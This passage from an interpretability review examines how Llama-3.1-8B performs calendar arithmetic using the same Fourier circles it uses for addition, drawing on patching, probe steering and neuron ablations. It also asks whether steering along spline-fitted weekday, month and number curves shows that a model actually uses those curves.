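The delay is not conclusive, because the probes searched only the five leading principal components. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues could see the circle of answers only after subtracting the effects of the inputs, so these probes may miss a circle that the model has already formed. Patching between calendar questions and ordinary sums provides stronger evidence.

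### Is the intermediate result 14 or February?

If Llama adds months by rotating around a circle, "six months after August" should give February directly, and sums of 2 and 14 would be represented by the same point. If it adds ordinary numbers (8 + 6 = 14) and then converts the result to a month, the activation at layer 18 should still represent 14.

Feucht and colleagues first copied results from addition into calendar questions, using the combined result subspaces of the two tasks. A patch from "6 + 8 =" into any question about months should then produce February. At layer 18, these patches gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks. For months, they did about as well as the model normally does on questions with the same sums.

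They then patched in the other direction, from calendar questions into ordinary sums. Copying the result of "six months after August" into a sum should make the model answer 14. Patches from month questions produced the expected number, or a number exactly 100 too high, in more than 60% of cases. The model may answer 114 instead of 14 because calendar questions never require it to represent the hundreds. The circles with periods up to 100 also cannot distinguish 14 from 114.

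For twenty months after October, the sum is 30, but a rotation round the month circle would end at June and leave no trace of 30. The sums 3 and 15 both lead to March, yet patching them into addition produced different numbers and never raised the probability of a month. Even when Llama had answered a month question incorrectly, the patch revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases. Llama's wrong answers therefore often come from failing to convert a correct sum into a month.

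The results for weekdays are less clear. The patched sums were consistently 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. A later steering experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues cannot explain this numbering. They also chose it after seeing the results, so the accuracy of the weekday patches is weaker evidence than that of the month patches.

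### Circles of ten in a year of twelve

To find out how Llama represents these sums, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on addition problems alone to predict the cosine and sine of a + b for every period from 1 to 150. They focused on periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which the probes recovered well. When they applied the same probes to calendar questions at layer 18, they also found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

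They then used the probes for steering. The question "What is four months after March?" corresponds to the sum 3 + 4 = 7, so moving the Fourier features to the angles for 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average over many prompts, the edits shifted probability towards the intended answers in every task.

But the edits needed a scaling factor of 10, which moved each Fourier feature to ten times its normal distance from the centre of its circle. Steering worked for most targets with the prompt "Seven months after January" but largely failed with "Three months after January". The researchers suggest that these features alone may not fully override later computation. Such a large edit shows that the directions can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence of their normal role than the patches are.

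Evidence about normal use comes from the neurons. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in the layer-18 MLP whose output lies largely within the result subspace, using a cut-off that they chose by eye. They found 28 for addition, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. The calendar tasks use subsets of the same 28, apart from one extra neuron for hours. The researchers then set neurons to zero while the model answered ordinary questions. The calendar results below are for offsets within one cycle:

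| Task | No change | The 28 neurons at zero | All other layer-18 neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |

Removing 28 neurons lowers accuracy far more than removing all the others in the layer, so the model normally relies on them in these tasks. Without them, accuracy on months is still well above the 8% expected from guessing, so other parts of the model also contribute. The result also depends on the wording. When the researchers rephrased the hours task as a question about the time of a flight, accuracy fell from 39% to 23% without the 28 neurons, but it also fell to 20% when only those neurons were left in the layer.

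The 28 neurons form groups by period. For example, a neuron whose activation repeats every five units also writes to the plane of the circle with period 5. Within each plane, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points to the sum. When the problem is to find the time four hours after 18:00, the arrow on the circle with period 10 points to 2, the last digit of 22.

Llama's gated neurons, like Qwen's, each multiply two factors. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons use this to combine the starting hour with the offset. In neuron 8887, one factor is active when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the offset is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The angle-addition identities require products like this, with one factor depending on each input. This fills part of the gap that Kantamneni and Tegmark left, but it does not show that the neurons compute the exact terms of the identities.

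Two of the neurons handle the period of 2 and together distinguish odd sums from even ones. Setting just these two to zero shifted probability towards neighbouring answers, such as the month before or after the correct one. This fits the scores for 14 and 15, since the circle with period 2 does the most to separate neighbouring numbers.

Llama-3.1-8B thus counts through the calendar using the same circles it uses for ordinary numbers. It does not seem to use its 7-day and 12-month circles for the addition. This is compatible with the edits by Engels and colleagues, which changed the starting day or month before the addition. The model may use the month circle to identify August, then convert August into 8 in a later step.

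Other models may work differently, and nobody has repeated these patches on Mistral. Feucht and colleagues tested only forward counting, not questions such as which month is four months before July, and they did not trace how Llama converts 14 into February. The circle of answers in layers 22 to 25 could help with that conversion, or it could just represent the finished answer.

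## Does steering along a curve show that the model uses the curve?

Researchers can study what a curve does, such as the circle of calendar answers late in Llama-3.1-8B, by pushing activations along it and seeing how the output changes. Wurgaft and colleagues did this in May 2026 and got more natural outputs along the curve than along a straight line. In October 2026, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim examined the parts of the weekday circle between adjacent days and found little evidence that they represent anything (*Spokes, Not a Ring*).

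### Fitting a curve through averages

To fit a curve, researchers run the model on many prompts, group the activations by the concept's value and average each group to get that value's centroid. They then draw a curve through every centroid using a cubic spline, a chain of cubic polynomials that meet without kinks. For weekdays and months, the spline closes into a loop.

The activations determine only the centroids. A weekday curve has seven, and the spline formula fills in everything between them.

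Let s(u) be the point on the spline at position u, and let c be a centroid. To steer from Monday to Thursday, a researcher moves t from 0 to 1 along one of two paths:

- chord: x(t) = (1 − t)c_Mon + t·c_Thu
- curve: x(t) = s((1 − t)u_Mon + t·u_Thu)

Suppose the seven days lie at equal steps around a circle of radius one. The spline through them stays within 0.3% of the circle. The path along the spline from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday and is never more than about 0.45 from the nearest day. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.81 from the nearest day and only 0.22 from the centre of the circle. The two paths therefore differ most in how close they stay to activations that the model has actually produced.

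### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

Wurgaft and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks that require simple addition. The model had to name the day up to seven days after a given day, the month up to seven months after a given month, the letter one or two places after a given letter, or the age of someone up to ten years older than Alice. They took activations after layer 28 at the last token of the prompt, grouped them by the correct answer, reduced them to 64 principal components and fitted a spline.

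They also fitted a curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities for the possible answers, with one extra entry for all other words. The distance between two outputs p and q is

d = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

The model's outputs form a circle because it gives some probability to the days next to the correct one. If it always gave the correct day a probability of 1, every pair of days would be the same distance apart and the outputs would not form a circle.

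Distances along the activation curve closely matched distances along the output curve, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations matched less closely, with correlations of 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. The high correlations along the curve for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers drew both curves through the values in their known order. Distance along either curve therefore has to grow with the number of steps between two values, and distances along two unrelated curves with fairly even steps would also have a correlation close to 1.

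The steering experiment is more informative. For up to 50 pairs of values in each task, the researchers moved the activation from one centroid to the other in 50 steps, along the spline or along the chord, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. They measured how far each output p was from the nearest point q on the output curve with the Bhattacharyya distance:

−ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The distance is 0 if the two are identical. If the natural output is split evenly between Tuesday and Wednesday, but the steered model gives half its probability to words that aren't days and a quarter to each of the two days, the distance is 0.35. The table shows the total for each kind of path, averaged over the pairs:

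| Task | Along the curve | Along the chord |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the chord's total is 2.8 times as large as the curve's. Probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday along the curve. Along the chord, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes had more probability than any single day.

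The comparison is somewhat biased against steering along the chord. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while steering along the chord replaced the entire activation with a point between two averages. This also removed whatever else the prompt had contributed, which may account for some of the extra distance. A cleaner test would move along the chord within the same 64 components and keep the rest.

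The researchers also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The search started from the chord and adjusted only the first 32 components. The resulting paths bent towards the activation curve and fit it better than the chord did, with an R² of 0.77 versus 0.42 for weekdays, 0.75 versus 0.32 for months, 0.78 versus 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 versus 0.24 for ages.

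This agreement supports a close link between the two curves, but the choice of layer makes it less surprising. Only the last few layers remain after layer 28, so to make the model answer Tuesday and then Wednesday, the search has to find activations that these layers convert into those answers. The most obvious ones lie near the Tuesday and Wednesday centroids.

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a layout that the model could not have learned from ordinary text. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model 2,048 words from a random walk across it. The activations for the words formed a curved sheet. Moving along one axis of the sheet changed the predicted position mainly along that axis, while straight paths again produced jumps. Following the fitted shape therefore has an advantage for unfamiliar sequences too.

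Goodfire, whose researchers ran the study, draws a broader conclusion in its post *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, which describes the curves as structures that models use internally and that also appear in their behaviour. But the study lists a limitation: all of its experiments control outputs directly, and none changes an intermediate quantity that the model needs for a later step. The layer-28 circle represents the answer, so moving along it changes the answer whether or not the model used the circle to compute that answer.

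### Predicted distributions

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) also compared a curve with a straight path, for a continuous quantity. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution, and examined its predictions for the next number. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities closely matched that distribution. For example, when the list had a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the predictions had about the same mean and spread.

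They varied the mean from 300 to 700 while keeping the standard deviation at 100, and then varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 while keeping the mean at 500. The activations at the commas formed two curves at right angles. The surface for all combinations of mean and standard deviation was not the sum of these two curves, so the model does not represent the two quantities completely independently.

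Sarfati and colleagues tried to steer last-layer activations from a mean of 300 to 500. Steering along the chord, by adding half the difference between the centroids for 300 and 700, brought the predicted mean to 500 but made the distribution much too wide. Steering along a spline kept the spread closer to 100. They plot these results but give no figures for the difference.

For comparison, an equal mixture of the two original distributions would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224. A straight path does not have to produce this kind of widening. If the model's logits followed the normal distribution exactly, averaging those for 300 and 700 would give

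−[(n − 300)² + (n − 700)²] / (4 × 100²) = −(n − 500)² / (2 × 100²) − 2

for each number n. The constant makes no difference to the probabilities, so the result is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of exactly 100. The failure of the chord must therefore depend on how the real model departs from this ideal, for instance in the probabilities it gives to numbers far from the mean.

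Sarfati and colleagues also steered with linear probes. They trained a classifier to recognize nine means from 300 to 700, which gave them one probe direction for each mean. Adding the difference between the probes for 700 and 300 again distorted the distribution. They also tried a path designed to follow the geometry by gradually changing the mix of probe directions. This kept the spread steady while the mean rose, but only between about 300 and 500, half the range.

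In another of their experiments, the model changed its prediction without any steering. The first 1,000 numbers in the list had a mean of 300, and the rest had a mean of 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. The predicted mean moved quickly to the new value, but the predicted distribution became wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The widening makes sense, because a sudden change in the numbers should make the model less certain about what comes next. It also means that the model did not follow the curve of constant spread on its way from 300 to 700. The model can therefore move between states on the curve without following the curve itself.

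### Release years, temperatures and colours

In Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, the concept is the release year of songs, films and books. Modell's method, the Manifold Probe, does not start with a centroid for each year. It searches for smooth functions of the year that a linear probe can predict well from activations, and then finds the direction in activation space that goes with each function. The fitted curve is

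φ(z) = f₁(z)u₁ + f₂(z)u₂ + … + f_d(z)u_d

where z is the year, each f is one of the functions and each u is its direction. If the year itself were the only predictable function, the curve would be a straight line.

Modell fitted the probe to Llama 2 7B using half of 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020, and tested it on the other half. The most predictable function was almost exactly the release year. Others rose and fell over the period, and after a rotation the first five roughly separated the decades. The activations therefore contain both a linear component and curved structure.

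Modell tested steering on 1,400 works from the test half, 200 from each decade. He added 100 times φ(z) at the last token of each title for a target year z, using a three-dimensional curve fitted separately at each layer. He repeated this for every layer and target year, making 2,240 edits for each prompt. He measured an edit's effectiveness by the probability the model gave to years within two years of the target.

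The edits worked best around layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade of the work. Their effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. The results also varied considerably with the target year. The model answered with a year about as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s.

Modell did not compare steering along the curve with steering along a straight direction, which the first function alone would have provided because it nearly equals the year. Heinzerling and Inui had already changed birth years in a related model by moving activations along single directions, so the success of steering with φ(z) does not show that its other two dimensions contributed. The edit also adds a separate vector for each target year to the existing activation, so it does not move the activation along the curve.

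Bhalla and colleagues tested whether moving between centroids changes the output, but they too did not compare their path with another. They used the layer-19 activations of Llama-3.1-8B for five concepts from their catalogue: temperature, age, year, colour and weekday. They divided each concept's range into 5 to 10 sections, found the centroid of each section and placed 5 to 10 evenly spaced points on the straight line between each pair of neighbouring centroids. They then added each point's displacement from the overall average to the activation of a fixed prompt.

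For temperature, the prompt continued with "which is", and the study tracked the probabilities of "freezing", "cold", "chilly", "nice", "warm", "hot" and "burning". For age, it tracked words such as "young" and "elderly". The probabilities changed smoothly and in a sensible order, although the study presents this only in plots. The results show that this part of the activation can affect the output, but they are weak evidence for curvature because the path is a chain of short straight segments. On a circle of seven days, the segment between two neighbours stays at least 0.90 of the radius from the centre, so it hardly differs from the curve.

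### Seven steps around the week

In all four studies, editing activations with points from a fitted path changed the output. Gupta and colleagues asked whether the points between one day and the next on such a path mean anything. For a representation to count as continuous, they required that activations at those points occur in normal use and affect the output as intermediate values of the concept would.

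They fitted a closed spline to the weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, but edited an earlier stage. In 20 sentence templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they changed the activation at the day's own token after layer 2:

x′ = x − c_day + s(u)

The intervention removes the average for the stated day and adds a point on the curve. The researchers then measured the output at the sentence's final full stop. They preferred ordinary sentences to calendar questions because a question about days forces the model to answer with a day. The seven day names had a combined probability of 0.739 after the calendar questions and 0.021 after the ordinary sentences.

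As the edit moved at a constant speed around the circle, the output changed in seven steps. It hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother change. The contrast between the slow change near days and the fast change between them also grew from layer to layer, so the final conversion into words was not the only cause of the steps.

A simple formula shows how even movement can produce steps. Let θ be the angle of the edit, with Monday at 0, and suppose the later layers turn it into

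output angle = θ − (0.9/7) sin 7θ

The slope of this function is 1 − 0.9 cos 7θ. At each of the seven days the slope is 0.1, so moving the activation by 1° moves the output by 0.1°. Halfway between two days the slope is 1.9. As the activation goes round the circle, the output also goes all the way round, but it is near one of the seven days most of the time.

Gupta and colleagues measured this kind of slope in the model with the Jacobian, a table of all the rates at which entries of one vector change with entries of another. If x is the layer-2 activation at the day and y is the layer-28 activation at the end of the sentence, then

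Jᵢⱼ = ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ

They summarized the table in a single number, the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A larger norm means that small changes to x have a larger effect on y on average. Because x has 4,096 entries, a small nudge of length ε in a random direction typically changes y by ε times the norm, divided by 64 (the square root of 4,096).

They calculated the norm at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre. It had seven low points, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards from the circle, forming the spokes in the study's title. They interpreted low sensitivity as a sign that the model normally produces activations in that region, because earlier experiments, including some by Heimersheim, had found that small changes to natural activations often have little effect.

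The next table shows how much more sensitive the model is between the days than at the days, for nudges in different directions:

| Direction of the nudge | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the curve | 3.71 times | 6.68 times | 1.34 times |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 times | 1.39 times | 0.98 times |
| Random, outside the space of the weekdays | 1.09 times | 1.25 times | 1.00 times |
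| All directions together (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 times | 1.30 times | 1.01 times |

The steps are clear along the curve, but sensitivity in all directions rises only modestly in Llama and not at all in GPT-2 XL. If the gaps were just regions the model rarely encounters, nudges in every direction should have a larger effect there. High sensitivity along the curve alone could also arise if later layers sort positions into seven categories with sharp boundaries between them.

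### Do the day names cause the steps?

A language model has a separate token for each day of the week, so its output could change in seven steps even if its internal representation were continuous. Gupta and colleagues tested this possibility in two ways.

First, they removed the 14 tokens for day names (each day with and without a leading space) and recalculated the probabilities of the remaining words. The overall effect of steering became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Next, they looked at how the logit of each token changed. The logit of a day name changed most near its own day, so it had one peak rather than seven. The sevenfold pattern was spread across the vocabulary and was strongest in words unrelated to weekdays. The output vectors of those words were no more similar to the day-name vectors than the output vectors of random words. The day names therefore strengthen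 the pattern but do not fully account for it.

They repeated the experiment with the calendar questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used. Edits at the starting day after layer 2 again produced steps, and edits at the answer position after layer 28 produced smooth changes. The sensitivity between days was 3.56 times as high along the curve and 1.22 times as high overall.

In these questions, however, one edit changes the starting day, which the model still has to use in a calculation, and the other changes the answer. Steering the starting day produced the correct new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never from layer 22 onwards. Steering the answer position never worked before layer 18 but worked 83% of the time by layer 31. The result at layer 28 may therefore be smooth because the model's answers can divide probability between two days, while the starting day is always one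 of seven words. It may also be smooth because only a few layers remain after layer 28, so small changes to the activation turn almost directly into small changes to the logits.

### What could the gaps represent?

Positions between Wednesday and Thursday could represent times of day, with Wednesday evening closer to Thursday than Wednesday morning is. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day's activation towards the previous day, and later times shift it towards the next. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern with sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday", but clock times moved the angle by at most 6.30°, while neighbouring days were about 44° to 60° apart. If a full day spanned the average gap of 51°, with noon at the centre, midnight would be almost 26° from noon.

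Of the variation between hours, 99.8% lay outside the plane of the weekdays. The largest principal component of these activations followed the clock time and was at 88° to that plane. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the angle by similar amounts, so even the small shifts may have little to do with the hour.

Gupta and colleagues got a clearer result from an intervention. They used 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour that the model predicted. Moving the weekday activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours (just over a minute), and random edits of the same size changed it by less than 0.03 hours. But edits of that size along the difference between "late" and "early" sentences, with the part along the curve removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.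 The model can therefore respond to an edit of this size at this place, so neither size nor place explains why moving along the curve had so little effect.

Another possibility is that the gaps represent uncertainty between two days. The researchers wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", covering five levels from certainty about one day to certainty about the other. They recorded the layer-28 activation at the final full stop. As the sentences became less certain, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle rather than into the gap. When both days were equally likely, the average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than when one was certain. For days two apart, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius. The typical angle between the activation and the nearest day's spoke hardly changed, staying at about a fifth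 of the angle between neighbouring days.

When a sentence was evenly balanced between two days, some activations lay near one day's spoke and others near the other's. Their average could fall in the gap between the spokes, where there were few individual activations. A centroid for uncertain prompts can therefore be an intermediate state that the model rarely produces. Five other sets of wording gave the same pattern, although the two groups were hard to tell apart for adjacent days.

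These sentences describe someone else's irregular schedule, not the model's uncertainty about its own answer. Wurgaft and colleagues have some evidence about this second kind of uncertainty from the larger Llama-3.1-70B. They asked for additions of up to 20 days, and the model became less certain as the number of days increased. The activations formed a separate circle for each range of additions, and moving around a circle changed the answer but kept the model's uncertainty at the level typical of that range. In both studies, then, uncertainty and the day change the activation in different directions.

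Finally, Gupta and colleagues checked whether ordinary web text produces activations in the gaps between days. They collected 49,678 passages of 16 tokens that each ended in a day name, used about a third of them to find the plane of the weekdays and analysed the rest. At first the gaps seemed to contain activations, because the typical spread for a single day was 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

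To find the cause, they replaced the day at the end of each passage with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. This removes any shift that the context applies equally to all the days, but not a rotation around the circle. The spread fell to 0.23 and the activations formed seven separate clusters, so context mostly shifts the whole circle without rotating it.

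We would expect seven clusters at a token that can only be one of seven words. The passages test whether context moves those words around the circle, but they don't include a concept that naturally takes values between them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete for this reason, and leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work. They also say that nobody yet knows whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. Another curve through the same seven centroids would cross different points in the gaps, so the high sensitivity there could, as they note, partly depend on where their spline runs.

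### What better steering establishes

Wurgaft and colleagues, and Sarfati and colleagues, have good evidence that steering along a fitted curve often works better than steering along a chord. The simplest explanation is that the curve stays closer to activations the model normally produces, so later layers can process the steered activations as usual. This finding is useful for controlling models, and it shows that a purely flat description of these activations is inadequate.

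But a system that makes no use of order could give the same result. Imagine a device that stores the seven weekday centroids on a circle of radius one. It names a day if the activation is within 0.5 of that day's centroid, and otherwise produces an unrelated word. Steering from Monday to Thursday would give:

| Path | Outputs in order |
|---|---|
| Curve | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday |
| Chord | Monday, unrelated words, Thursday |

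The curve stays within 0.5 of the nearest day's centroid. The chord never comes closer than 0.68 to Tuesday or Wednesday, so the output jumps from Monday to Thursday, much like the teleportation in Llama. But the device only looks up the nearest centroid, so the points between two days have no meaning of their own. The order of its outputs comes from the positions of the centroids and the path the researcher chose.

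Llama's probabilities change more gradually than the device's outputs, at least at layer 28, but a gradual change alone doesn't show that the intermediate points have a meaning. If a steered model gives half its probability to Wednesday and half to Thursday, the activation could represent a time between the two days, uncertainty about which day it is, or nothing the model would represent without steering. The experiments with clock times and uncertain schedules make the first two interpretations less likely for weekdays.

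The answer may differ for concepts that are truly continuous. Sarfati and colleagues can give their model a list with a mean of 350 and compare its activation with a point interpolated between 300 and 400. Their interpolated probe directions resembled those trained on intermediate means, which is some evidence that the space between the fitted points is meaningful there. Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a small video model that predicts a car's movement in a valley. Steering along the curve produced images of the car moving smoothly through intermediate positions, while steering along the chord made the car blur and then jump. Those intermediate positions are physically possible and appeared in the model's training data.

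A model doesn't necessarily move along a curve, even when every point on the curve has a meaning. In a normal run, a prompt about Thursday produces an activation near Thursday without first passing through Tuesday and Wednesday. To show that a model computes by moving along a curve, researchers need evidence about the components that move the activation. Such evidence exists for the attention heads that compare character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For calendar questions in Llama-3.1-8B, the evidence suggests that the model uses ordinary addition instead, even though researchers can steer its answers along a circle of days or months.
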